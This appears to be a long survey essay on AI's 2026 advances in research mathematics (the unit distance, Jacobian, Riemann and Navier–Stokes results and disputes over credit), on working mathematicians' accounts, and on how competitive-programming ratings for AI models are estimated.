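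Bᶠ is a fixed power of Aᶠ, so the number of unit distances grows at least as fast as n¹⁺ᵋ, where ε = log B / log A. If A were 1,000 and B were 2, ε would be about 0.1. The simplified proof gives only 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any positive value refutes the conjecture. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians behind the simplified proof, then raised the exponent to 1.014114 (Senger, 2026, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*). Even with that exponent, the number of points must grow about 2 × 10²¹-fold to double the guaranteed average number of neighbours per point. The best upper limit on the exponent is still 4/3, proved in 1984.

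*Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a later formal check in Lean that is only 14,831 lines long and assumes two older published results instead of proving them.

One reason nobody had found the construction is that the natural way to generalise the grid gives no hint that a sequence of growing number systems would do better. That way is to take more and more points from one larger system, and Sawin points out that this gives Erdős's bound again whichever system one picks. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of growing systems, but found them "very scary" because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail. Most other people had probably been trying to prove the conjecture, since Erdős believed it.

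Another of the nine, Melanie Matchett Wood, thinks a similar group of experts could have found a counterexample with about as much work as the nine spent reading the AI's. But without the AI's proof, nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. She attributes the model's advantage as much to trying an unpopular direction as to mathematical depth.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, at first thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished, and was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it. He had expected a proof to need a major new idea, whereas a counterexample might come from trying many things. He would still have recommended the paper for publication in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Daniel Litt, who had been cautious about the olympiad gold, called the disproof the first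 autonomous AI result that excited him in itself and not just as a leading indicator.

### From the Jacobian conjecture to the Riemann hypothesis

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches areas or volumes near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map is reversible near every point. The conjecture was that another polynomial map must then reverse the whole map, as (x − y², y) does in the example.

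The counterexample is a map of degree 7 in three dimensions. Its determinant is constant, but it sends different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. Liu reports that researchers verified the counterexample in the proof checker Isabelle within a day. The map's origin was harder to understand. Terence Tao published an explanation, but Weinreich (2026) notes in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* that Tao disclosed it was a report of AI-generated thoughts.

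On 1 August OpenAI released ten results from an internal version of its next model, Astra. One proves that some groups are not sofic, meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate them in a particular way. Others disprove Connes's rigidity conjecture about groups and improve the limits on how densely balls can pack in high dimensions. OpenAI said that finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000. The model produced the arguments and formalised them in Lean, and people used it to prepare the manuscripts.

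The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. It concerns the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, where it equals zero at infinitely many points. The hypothesis is that all of these zeros, apart from the negative even numbers, have real part 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a simple estimate.

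Alpöge announced the proof as joint work with Claude and released about 17 million lines of Lean with a short note instead of a conventional paper. The next day the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its mathematical library, certified that the code proved the standard statement. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, distinguish this kind of verification from understanding. The certification gave mathematicians grounds for accepting the theorem but did not explain why the argument works.

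Yang-Hui He writes in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that professional mathematicians had posed the question in nearly all the results up to September. One exception was Erdős problem 1196, which an amateur with school-level mathematics used an AI to solve. He also writes that AI had not yet proposed a major conjecture of its own that was both interesting and hard enough for mathematicians to work on. The year's results are therefore much stronger evidence that AI can solve research problems than that it can choose them.

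### Disputes over credit and weaker variants

Two of the ten August results led to complaints about missing credit. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University told Scientific American (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*) that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016. He called the missing credit research misconduct. The proof about sofic groups combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI originally said there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade, but later corrected the wording.

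Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper and blamed the exaggeration on the publicity. Andreas Thom, who co-authored the 2019 paper, called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary". Missing citations also mislead forecasters, because they make a result look further from existing work than it is. Lean can't detect them, because it checks whether an argument is valid, not where its ideas came from. But mathematicians also build on one another's recent papers, so a result with an uncredited source is less original but still research.

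Wood raised a subtler problem with the unit distance paper, which left out closely related earlier work. If a human author did this, colleagues would assume the author hadn't known of the work. That assumption fails for a model trained on much of the literature.

Liu also asks people not to claim major progress on a famous conjecture after solving a weak variant of it. The clearest dispute of this kind was over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in finite time. In September OpenAI released a proof that this can happen when an external force acts on the fluid. Being able to choose the force makes a breakdown easier to construct.

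Weinreich described the announcement as a resolution of the Millennium problem, and Yang-Hui He was no longer sure whether five or six of the prize problems remained. Liu points out that the announced result was not for the unforced problem, and also reports a dispute about whether the Lean statement matched the informal one. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof for the unforced equations, with about 600,000 lines of Lean but without the numerical part of the argument.

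The Jacobian result differs in that it refutes the conjecture as mathematicians had long stated it, though the two-dimensional case is still open.

### How often the attempts succeeded

The largest sample is OpenAI's release of 6 October, which contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results. All came from one internal model that had attempted about 4,000 problems, which gives a rough success rate of 9.3 per cent (372 out of 4,000).

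One reason is that a family of results is not always a correct solution. OpenAI classed 63 per cent of the families as full solutions, and about half the collection was unverified at release. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Alex Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). If both proportions applied evenly and every unverified result were wrong, the rate would fall to 2.9 per cent, but the true rate is probably well above that.

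OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Liu attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and adds that OpenAI revised another fourteen manuscripts within days. The seventeen make up 2.4 per cent of the total. More errors are likely, because specialists could not have read hundreds of papers in that time. Yang-Hui He reports general agreement that the collection ranges from Fields Medal-level work to claims that are wrong.

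The choice of problems is the other source of uncertainty, since neglected questions would produce a much higher rate than famous ones. The rise from Aletheia's 0.7 per cent therefore doesn't measure how much AI improved between the two studies.

An AI system can prove major theorems even if it solves few of the problems it attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3 per cent) that Adamczewski and Bloom chose for their difficulty. At the same rate, it would solve 120 problems from a list of 4,000, and a company could announce the most impressive solutions. Litt observed in May that the best autonomous AI mathematics had come from attempting whole lists of problems and solving some of them.

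The conditions also differed. Adamczewski and Bloom capped the budget and allowed no human help, whereas OpenAI used a large swarm of agents for its Navier–Stokes proof, and Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. Extra computation and expert guidance may each have been decisive on some problems, but the unit distance disproof came from a single attempt without mathematical guidance. The choice of problem probably mattered more there, because the conjecture was false and the tools for refuting it already existed.

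### What the dates show

These are the intervals from the first olympiad gold in July 2025, to the nearest month:

| Result | Date | Months after gold |
|---|---|---|
| Minor Erdős problems | January 2026 | 6 |
| Unit distance conjecture | May 2026 | 10 |
| Jacobian conjecture, three or more dimensions | July 2026 | 12 |
| OpenAI's ten results | August 2026 | 12 |
| Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | 16 |

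The researchers surveyed in 2023 had expected AI to take at least 17 years to go from matching the best Putnam entrants to solving a long-standing open problem. These results show that a long delay between contests and research was not inevitable. The length of the delay also depends heavily on which problem is used to measure it, since a forecast about "an open problem" would have come true in January, one about a famous conjecture in May, and one about a Millennium Prize problem in November.

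The date when AI first became capable of gold is also uncertain. An AI system narrowly missed gold in July 2024, so a system capable of it could have existed at any time in the twelve months before the next olympiad. The delay between gold-level ability and the disproof of the unit distance conjecture was therefore between 10 and 22 months.

A single case in which contest progress came before research progress does not show that one caused the other. Larger models, more computation and training on checkable answers could have produced both, with contest results appearing first because the problems are shorter. One interval also does not show how much the delay would differ in another subject.

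Comparing companies gives limited evidence of whether contest results indicate research capability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal results in 2025, but Anthropic's models helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture and prove the Riemann hypothesis. A company evidently didn't need a 2025 medal to contribute to such research, though Anthropic's models may have had similar contest ability without an announced result.

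By May 2026, the unit distance disproof had given forecasters more direct evidence of AI's research ability than an olympiad medal. After studying it, Gowers bet that AI's progress in mathematics would not level off soon, and that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than expected. The Jacobian counterexample came two months later.

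## What working mathematicians report from using AI

Many mathematicians now use AI models in their research. Their accounts cover what test scores and lists of theorems leave out, such as where AI saves time, which mistakes recur and whether a model's ideas are new. But the accounts are harder to interpret than scores, because nobody knows for certain how a project would have gone without AI.

### Literature searches and routine work

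Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. They most often mentioned using AI to learn about techniques from unfamiliar fields. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, used to face a 500-page textbook without knowing whether any of it applied to his problem. AI now points him to the results he needs.

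Daniel Litt doubted that this helps much. In January 2026 he told Epoch AI that he would be sceptical of any claimed productivity gain above "a percent or two", because most research doesn't get stuck on finding papers. If a mathematician spends 4% of their time on searches and AI halves that, it saves them 2%. Older colleagues had told him that Google also made mathematicians more productive, but the effect is hard to see.

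Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University estimated in April 2026 that he spent about two thirds of his time using AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. His estimate doesn't show how much AI helps him, since he may spend some of that time checking bad answers.

In 2025, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and two Google DeepMind researchers ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months, but his team needed only a day or two for each, often in fields they didn't know well. The team also reported the attempts that brought no improvement, which were about two thirds of the total.

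Others use AI for small parts of a larger project. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez got ChatGPT to construct a cellular automaton (a grid whose cells change by a fixed rule) with properties he needed. He thought it would have been very difficult to find even with a computer program. When Litt needs to prove an inequality, he starts by having a model write code to explore it. Klainerman has AI explain papers, check calculations and test examples, but warns that a plausible answer can fail to address the central difficulty.

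### Finding a proof

Ernest Ryu of UCLA gave one of the most detailed accounts of finding a proof with AI. In October 2025 he returned to a problem about Yurii Nesterov's 1983 method for finding the lowest point of a function. Each step of the method depends on the slope and on the steps before it, like the motion of a ball rolling downhill. Nobody had proved that the method always settles at the lowest point, and Ryu had tried and failed several times.

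ChatGPT kept giving Ryu incorrect proofs, but the steps before the error were often correct and interesting. He checked each answer and put the good parts into a new prompt. He proved a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later. He thought it good enough for a top optimisation journal. His earlier failures make it more believable that ChatGPT helped, though he may also have been luckier or more persistent this time.

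Ravi Vakil of Stanford and two colleagues used systems built on Google's Gemini to study ways of placing spheres in certain geometric spaces. They first asked the AI to prove a simpler case. The proof was so clear that they could see how the general argument should go, so they sketched that argument and the AI filled in the details.

Vakil wondered whether the idea belonged to the mathematicians or to the model. He first said he would have found the proof himself given enough time, then said he wasn't sure, so an outsider can't tell from his account whose idea it was.

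In May 2026 Ronnie Cheng told Liu over lunch that he had just finished a paper on matroids and that GPT-5.5 Pro could not prove its main results. Cheng delayed posting the paper so that Liu's group could try their own systems on those results. This was a cleaner test because no system could have copied the unpublished proof. Three runs of Rethlas produced only drafts that failed the system's own checks, but the larger system Danus succeeded. It established 3,157 intermediate facts, of which the main theorem needed 499.

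An expert's hints at the start still saved time for Liu's later system Pharos, which found its new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture in under 12 hours instead of almost 20.

### Checking and explaining

Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich said that language models became good conversation partners during 2025, even though much of what they said was wrong. He found their mistakes strange because a trained person would hardly ever make so many basic errors while also having subtle, original and correct ideas. Mathematicians can often trust the easy steps in a colleague's proof if the hard ones are right, but this is unsafe with a model's proof.

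Bad papers also take longer to dismiss than they used to. Litt counted 12 or 13 new algebraic geometry papers in September and October 2025 that mentioned the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, in the title or abstract. All but one were nonsense. He used to recognise such a paper in ten seconds, but by then he needed a few minutes, and in the worst case had to read to the middle.

AI can do some of the work of checking proofs, though ordinary model reviews miss a lot. Liu and two colleagues put a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a question in number theory, through twelve rounds of checks with three leading AI systems. None found an error. Their group's checker, OSVerify, then found one that affected three places in the draft. OSVerify uses one AI agent to look for possible errors and another to decide whether each is real.

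Liu also reports a more systematic comparison that used a deliberately weak model. The table shows the share of wrong solutions each method rejected when it could reject at most 5 per cent of the correct ones.

| Method | Solutions to Putnam contest problems | Solutions to First Proof problems |
|---|---|---|
| One judgement by the model | 0% | 0% |
| Vote among 16 judgements | 38% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 58% |

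OSVerify did better than voting on both, but it still accepted about two in five of the wrong research-level solutions. Its developers ran the comparison. Stronger models would presumably do better.

Mathematicians complain more about AI's explanations than about its proofs. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao said at the congress that AI was fairly good at producing and verifying proofs, but that even the people who write the prompts may not understand the result. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Levent Alpöge, told Fortune (2026) that one can check the counterexample but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". But AI-written proofs can be clear and elegant, as Vakil's was.

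A case from Liu's group suggests that the problem is not limited to writing style. The agent Rethlas disproved a conjecture about certain polynomials attached to matroids but did not connect its construction to a second conjecture. The human authors turned the counterexample into a general method and used it to refute that conjecture too.

### Posing questions

AI sometimes finds something nobody asked about. Jordan Ellenberg, Geordie Williamson and three colleagues were studying the network of all orders of a pack of cards, in which two orders are linked if swapping two cards turns one into the other. They were looking for parts of the network where a quantity called the d-invariant is high. In October 2025, a DeepMind researcher ran AlphaEvolve on the problem overnight, and it wrote a program of about 50 lines that did very well.

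Ellenberg noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of 2. Williamson (2026) recalls in *AI and humanity's long conversation* that the team then spent several days working out what the program meant. The program was building enormous hypercubes, the higher-dimensional versions of the cube, inside a network that mathematicians had studied for decades. AlphaEvolve produced the pattern, but people recognised it and saw why it was interesting.

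Pharos came closer to inventing a concept. Henry Bosch told it that two problems he and Alec Shelley were working on, one about networks of shortest paths and one about a kind of billiards, might fit a common framework. In less than an hour it wrote a manuscript that unified them, including the definition the framework depends on. The authors then spent several days cleaning up the proof. The example is small, and a person suggested looking for a framework, but it is evidence against the view that AI can't produce useful definitions at all.

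In *Daniel Litt*, a September 2026 interview published by the investment firm a16z, Li and Litt (2026) describe models as good at calculating, combining known techniques and searching huge spaces, but still struggling with intuition, theory building and choosing the right questions.

### How far to trust the reports

Successes with AI are much easier to hear about than failures. Suppose 100 mathematicians each give a model 20 open problems, and it solves 2 per cent of them. That makes about 40 successes to tell reporters about, yet about two thirds of the mathematicians will have had none. In April, Tao described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Williamson said he can now do in 20 minutes an experiment that once took two weeks, but that most of the time it doesn't work.

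Some users also had better tools than their colleagues. Litt said in January 2026 that models were not very good at algebraic geometry. In the same month, Vakil's team posted its result in that field. The team had worked with researchers then at DeepMind and used a system that was not open to the public, so both reports may be accurate.

Mathematicians' experiences with AI vary by field, even when they use the same tools. Litt suspected that models were stronger in optimisation because OpenAI employed optimisation experts who had produced training data. Ryu's success was in optimisation, so a survey of his colleagues would probably be more favourable than a survey of Litt's.

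Ties to AI companies are another possible source of bias. Ryu took a job at OpenAI a few months after sharing his result, Alpöge works at Anthropic, and Weinreich points out that Tao recorded a video interview for OpenAI. Such ties matter less for a proof that others can check than for a general impression of how useful AI is. A favorable view may also come before the job, since people impressed by AI are more likely to join an AI company. Liu, who built several of the systems described here, calls his own notes biased.

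Even users with no stake in AI may misjudge its benefit. Litt thought people were probably misreporting how much models helped them, partly because a new tool is fun to use, and complained that many talked about accelerating science without running rigorous tests. None of the accounts above measures how much mathematicians produce with and without AI.

Mathematicians could measure AI's effect on their work by listing comparable questions in advance and drawing lots to decide which they may use AI on. Such a study would be slow, and its organisers would have to judge the quality of the results as well as count them. Better records would also make single cases more informative. Jiang and colleagues recommend recording the exact problem, the model and tools, the computation used, every human intervention and the review history. With such a record, Vakil might have been able to trace where his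 idea came from.

### What changed people's minds

Litt's views are the easiest to follow because he bet on them. In March 2025 he gave Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, 3:1 odds that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Those odds make sense only if he thought he had at least a 75 per cent chance of winning. That July, he responded cautiously to the olympiad gold.

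In January 2026 Daniel Litt still put the open problems that AI had solved at the level of an easy or middling olympiad problem. A month later he wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He said his view had changed gradually over the past year. He gave no single cause, but at about that time he was analysing the first batch of First Proof problems, and he concluded that the technology was very likely "bigger than the computer". Research problems therefore seem to have changed his mind more than the olympiad medal did.

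Williamson had used AI in mathematics for years, but he admits that as recently as 2024 he predicted language models would not be able to give mathematicians useful answers. His experience with AlphaEvolve came in October 2025, yet when he began preparing his congress lecture in May 2026, he still thought he needed several slides to persuade colleagues that language models could sometimes help with research. By the time he wrote up the lecture that autumn, many mathematicians were routinely using AI for everything from grammar to proofs.

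Yang-Hui He followed the contests more closely. In a 2024 review, he treated language models as the least mature of three ways AI could help mathematics. In July 2025, he was joking to audiences that AI was about as good as Terence Tao was at twelve, and that they should start to worry when it matched Tao at sixteen. He now calls both the review and the joke outdated, and has spent a month discussing the two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture with chatbots.

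For others, the medal was a reason to try AI. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians who had dismissed models as too unreliable began experimenting with them after the 2025 olympiad. Ryu was among those who paid more attention, and his own tests then convinced him. Olympiad gold suggested to these mathematicians that their earlier judgement might be out of date, though it didn't show what AI could do for their research.

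The AI theorems of 2026 persuaded some people whom contest results and chatbots had not. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, used to respond to Yang-Hui He's enthusiasm about AI over lunch with calm counterexamples. Wiles said "I think I have chosen a good time to retire" shortly after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts in October.

However, experience of using AI did not reliably predict what it would later be able to do. In April 2026 Tao, who knew the tools as well as almost anyone, compared models to jumping robots that can sometimes get over a six-foot wall but are nowhere near the Everests of mathematics. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis seven months later. Users' reports describe the models they have tried, and in 2026 such reports went out of date within months.

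### Tsimerman's forecast

Jacob Tsimerman made the boldest forecast by a leading mathematician. The day after receiving his Fields Medal in July 2026 and announcing that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, he told Understanding AI that "very shortly AI will become robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians now do. *ICM 2026* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2026) reports that he put this a few years away in his congress lecture, where he also said he expected some version of today's mathematics to be lost and told the audience that "it's ok to grieve that".

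He pointed out that people had said AI could talk but would never do mathematics, and then that it could do contest mathematics but never research. Those claims had failed, and he expected the claim that AI cannot build theories to fail too. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is similarly impatient with such shifting doubts. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said that it would be time to panic when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem.

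AI's past progress is a good reason to doubt claims that it will never build theories. It is weaker evidence of when AI will do so, because the next ability may take more or less time to develop than the last. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thought the evidence was consistent both with AI continuing to progress towards new ideas and with its progress stopping before it reaches them.

Yu Deng, another of that year's Fields medallists, expected AI to help mathematicians rather than replace them. He thought people would supply new theories while AI worked out technical details, and that people would count more of the work as technical detail as AI improved. Ellenberg had made much the same prediction in a 2014 book. Deng and Tsimerman agree that AI will take over much of what mathematicians do today, but they disagree about whether people will always find something else to do that AI can't do better.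 Past automation is a poor guide to that question, because earlier machines didn't improve at every part of the subject at once.

Klainerman replies that the forecast rests on a mistaken view of the purpose of mathematics, which is to discover important truths and understand how they are connected. In his view, proofs only confirm the discoveries. He gives the example of OpenAI's result on fluids with an external force, whose solutions, he says, are so complicated and unphysical that they reveal little about real fluids. He would once have considered it professional malpractice to encourage anyone to construct them by hand. He would much rather know whether fluid flows stay smooth for all but some exceptional starting conditions.

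In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) similarly calls theorems the "residue" of mathematical work and human understanding its product. This is a good answer to the claim that a supply of proofs would finish mathematics. Litt made the point by imagining a library that contains a proof of every theorem and guides who can explain them. He wrote that mathematicians would be thrilled and would immediately start asking questions.

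This is a weak answer to Tsimerman, whose forecast covers conjectures and definitions as well as proofs. The guides in Litt's library are also better at explaining mathematics than any person. If AI became that good, people could still study mathematics to understand it, but universities might pay fewer of them to do so. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University told Understanding AI that younger mathematicians are generally more anxious because they are less established.

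The mathematicians Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus, who commented on Google's AlphaProof Nexus that autumn, held views closer to Deng's. In *KI in der Mathematik* (2026), they saw clear progress but thought existing systems could not replace people.

### Refusing to use AI

Some mathematicians reject AI altogether. Weinreich argues that writing a proof is essential to understanding it, and that a paper is valuable largely as evidence that its author has understood the proof. Weinreich fears that mathematicians who have AI write both their proofs and the explanations of them will be like a novice who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure to win one game or draw both, but contributes nothing to either.

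Weinreich's essay led to the Association for Human Mathematics. More than 100 mathematicians launched it in September 2026, and it soon had about 700 members. A group of Fields medallists issued a milder statement, which described a "severe misalignment" between AI companies and mathematicians. It attracted 8,000 signatures, although signing a statement takes less commitment than joining an association.

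After OpenAI's October release, the association objected that mathematicians had not asked for the work. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) imagines G. H. Hardy making the same objection to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught mathematician who sent him pages of strange new identities. Aaronson agrees that mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better, but he has no doubt that people would find new uses for the ideas in the 372 families of results if they came to understand them.

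Published accounts of working with AI leave out mathematicians who refuse to use it. This may not make the accounts much too favourable, because mathematicians can refuse to use AI and still think it is capable. Weinreich, for example, expects the mathematical profession as we know it to end once models that can write whole papers are widely available, and calls on mathematicians to oppose them for that reason.

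## What a competitive-programming rating measures

One advantage of a contest rating over a medal is that it can keep rising after a model has passed almost every human. But researchers estimate most of the ratings quoted for AI models from past contests rather than live ones, and their choice of method can change the result by hundreds of points.

### From ratings to chances

Codeforces ratings work much like the Elo ratings used in chess. If contestant A's rating is d points higher than contestant B's, the probability that A finishes ahead of B is about

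1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

When a contestant rated 2700 competes against one rated 2100, the rating difference d is 600. The higher-rated contestant finishes ahead with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−600/400)), or about 97 per cent.

Problems have ratings too. A contestant has an even chance of solving a problem whose rating equals their own, and someone rated 2700 would solve a problem rated 3000 about 15 per cent of the time.

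### Rating a model after the contest

Quan and colleagues estimate a model's rating like this:

1. Take a past contest for which the standings and the participants' ratings are public.
2. Let the model attempt every problem, and send its programs to the Codeforces judge.
3. Work out the model's score and find where it would have placed.
4. Find the rating at which the formula predicts that place, by adding up each participant's chance of beating the model.

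Suppose a model would have come tenth in a contest with 100 participants, all rated 1500. Each participant's chance of beating it must then be about 10 per cent, which gives the model a rating of about 1882. Second place would give 2176 and first place 2298. Even a much better model could not get a higher rating from this contest, because there are no stronger participants to compare it with. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) mentions this problem with Division 2 contests, where the best models now do so well that their ratings may be statistical outliers.

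Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, treat each problem as an opponent and estimate the rating that best explains which problems the model solved, without using contest standings. Unlike a simple success rate, this rating accounts for difficulty. OpenAI's o4-mini-high solved 75 per cent of the problems on two pointers and only 37 per cent of those on segment trees, but its rating was higher on segment trees (2495 against 1923) because those problems were much harder.

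The third method in the table is from OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which rated the company's o3 model.

| Source | Submissions per problem | Treatment of time | Contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quan and colleagues | 8 | Assumes the model submits in the first minute | All except Division 1 |
| *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* | 10 | Gives the model a typical human score for each problem it solves | Division 1, including combined rounds |
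| Zheng and colleagues | 1 | Ignores speed | All divisions |

Codeforces awards more points for faster solutions. Zheng and colleagues estimate that assuming instant submission adds 200 to 300 points to a model's rating.

The number of submissions also understates how many programs a system writes. For each problem, OpenAI generated 1,162 programs with o3 and used a learned scoring function to choose up to ten. On one problem rated 2300, only six of the 1,162 were correct, yet the first one submitted passed. Ten programs picked at random would have included a correct one about 5 per cent of the time. OpenAI's published rating therefore measures the whole system's ability to write a correct program and then recognise it.

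### Two ratings for one model

OpenAI reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini, while Zheng and colleagues measured 2116 for o4-mini-high, the same model set to reason for longer. Under the rating formula, a contestant rated 2719 would finish ahead of one rated 2116 in 97 per cent of contests.

OpenAI had allowed the model several attempts and a terminal, while Zheng and colleagues had allowed neither. When they allowed ten attempts at the medium reasoning setting, the rating rose from 1793 to 2334. They suspect that tools explain most of the remaining gap of about 400 points, but did not test this. With a terminal, a model can compile its program, run the sample cases and compare its answers with those of a slow program that is easier to get right.

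A model's rating also depends on which contests are used. The rating of o4-mini-high ranged from 1840 in combined Division 1 and 2 rounds to 2235 in educational ones. It also fell from above 2300 to around 1900 in the most recent contests. Zheng and colleagues suggest that organisers may have started choosing problems that are difficult for models, to make cheating less useful.

Once a model solves nearly every problem, solving a few more can change its rating a lot. In *Stellar Colosseum*, Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a harness on 222 Codeforces problems. The system solved 213, for a rating of 3918. When the harness could also run the programs on test inputs, the system solved 218, and the five extra problems raised its rating by 345 points to 4263. If it had solved all 222, the formula would have given no finite rating. For comparison, Codesota's *LiveCodeBench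 Pro* puts the best humans at about 3800. The score shows that the system was very strong, but the problems were too easy to establish its exact level.

### The record from AlphaCode to 2026

DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) and AlphaCode 2 (2023) generated up to a million programs for each problem and submitted ten. AlphaCode 2 solved almost twice as many problems as the original and did better than about 85 per cent of Codeforces contestants. OpenAI later estimated its own models' Codeforces ratings at 808 for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, 1258 for o1-preview, 1673 for o1 and 2724 for an early version of o3. The o3 estimate, from February 2025, would have put it among the top 200 active contestants in the world.

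Results on new problems are better evidence, because they rule out contamination.

| Date | Contest | AI result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) | OpenAI scored 213 of 600, close to the middle of the field |
| July 2025 | AtCoder finals, heuristic | OpenAI came second |
| 2025 | IOI | OpenAI reached gold level, behind five of 330 contestants |
| September 2025 | ICPC World Finals | OpenAI solved 12 of 12 problems and Google 10 |
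| July 2026 | AtCoder finals, heuristic | OpenAI came first |
| July 2026 | AtCoder finals, algorithmic | OpenAI came first with five of five problems |
| August 2026 | IOI | Nvidia scored 535.4, against 498.27 for the best human |

In the 2025 heuristic final, Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, beat OpenAI's model by about 9.5 per cent after ten hours, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). A year later the organisers chose a problem meant to favour people, but OpenAI won easily. In Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match OpenAI's score.

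In the algorithmic final, OpenAI scored 8,300 points and the runner-up 4,300. Two of the five problems went unsolved by humans. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the model was comparable to GPT-5.6 and ran with a small harness and no internet access. Borys Minaiev of OpenAI said the company could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

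An official ICPC judge evaluated OpenAI's programs in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). But nobody from the IOI supervised Nvidia's run in 2026, though Ficek and colleagues say it followed the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. People and AI systems did not have equal computing power in any of these contests.

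### A hand-built system and a general model

For the 2024 IOI, OpenAI trained o1 further on programming and designed a procedure especially for the contest. The resulting system, o1-ioi, worked as follows:

1. It split each task into its subtasks and wrote 10,000 programs for each.
2. It generated test inputs, ran the programs on them and grouped the programs whose outputs agreed.
3. It ranked the groups using a scoring method that OpenAI had tuned on earlier olympiads.
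4. It submitted up to 50 programs per task, starting with the hardest subtasks.

The model scored 213 points, while 50 programs chosen at random would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per task, it would have scored 362, just above the gold cutoff. The model had therefore written many correct programs that the selection procedure failed to pick out.

OpenAI later gave the same tasks to o3 with a much simpler procedure. o3 wrote about 1,000 programs per task from a single prompt, and the 50 that had taken the most computation to generate were submitted. This scored 395.64, well above the threshold for gold. During training, o3 had learned to write a slow, simple program to check a fast one, which replaced part of the hand-built procedure.

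*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* concludes that large-scale reinforcement learning can replace such contest-specific methods. That is a fair reading of the scores, but o3 was also a later model with much more training. The paper does not report a score for o3 with the o1-ioi procedure, so the result doesn't show that specialised methods no longer helped.

Nvidia's experience suggests that training a model specifically on contest problems still helps. The small model that Ficek and colleagues tested on the 2025 IOI averaged only 130 points before this training. The training more than doubled its score and took it past Nvidia's much larger general model, which averaged about 273. But GLM-5.2, a general model from another developer, beat the specialised model, averaging about 396 in the same test with no special training by Nvidia.

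A forecaster can infer more about a model's other abilities from its contest score if the model is general rather than prepared for the contest. At the 2025 ICPC finals, GPT-5, which anyone could use, solved 11 of the 12 problems, and an experimental OpenAI model solved the last. GPT-5's result was good evidence about a product people were already using for ordinary programming. Nvidia's IOI score of 535.4 mostly shows what a company can achieve when it prepares for that contest.

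### Strengths and weaknesses in June 2025

*LiveCodeBench Pro* was the best-known argument that high ratings exaggerated what models could do. Olympiad medallists sorted its 584 problems by the skills required. With one attempt and no tools, o4-mini-high solved 83 per cent of the easy problems (rated up to 2000), 53 per cent of the medium ones and, like every other model tested, none of the hard ones (above 3000).

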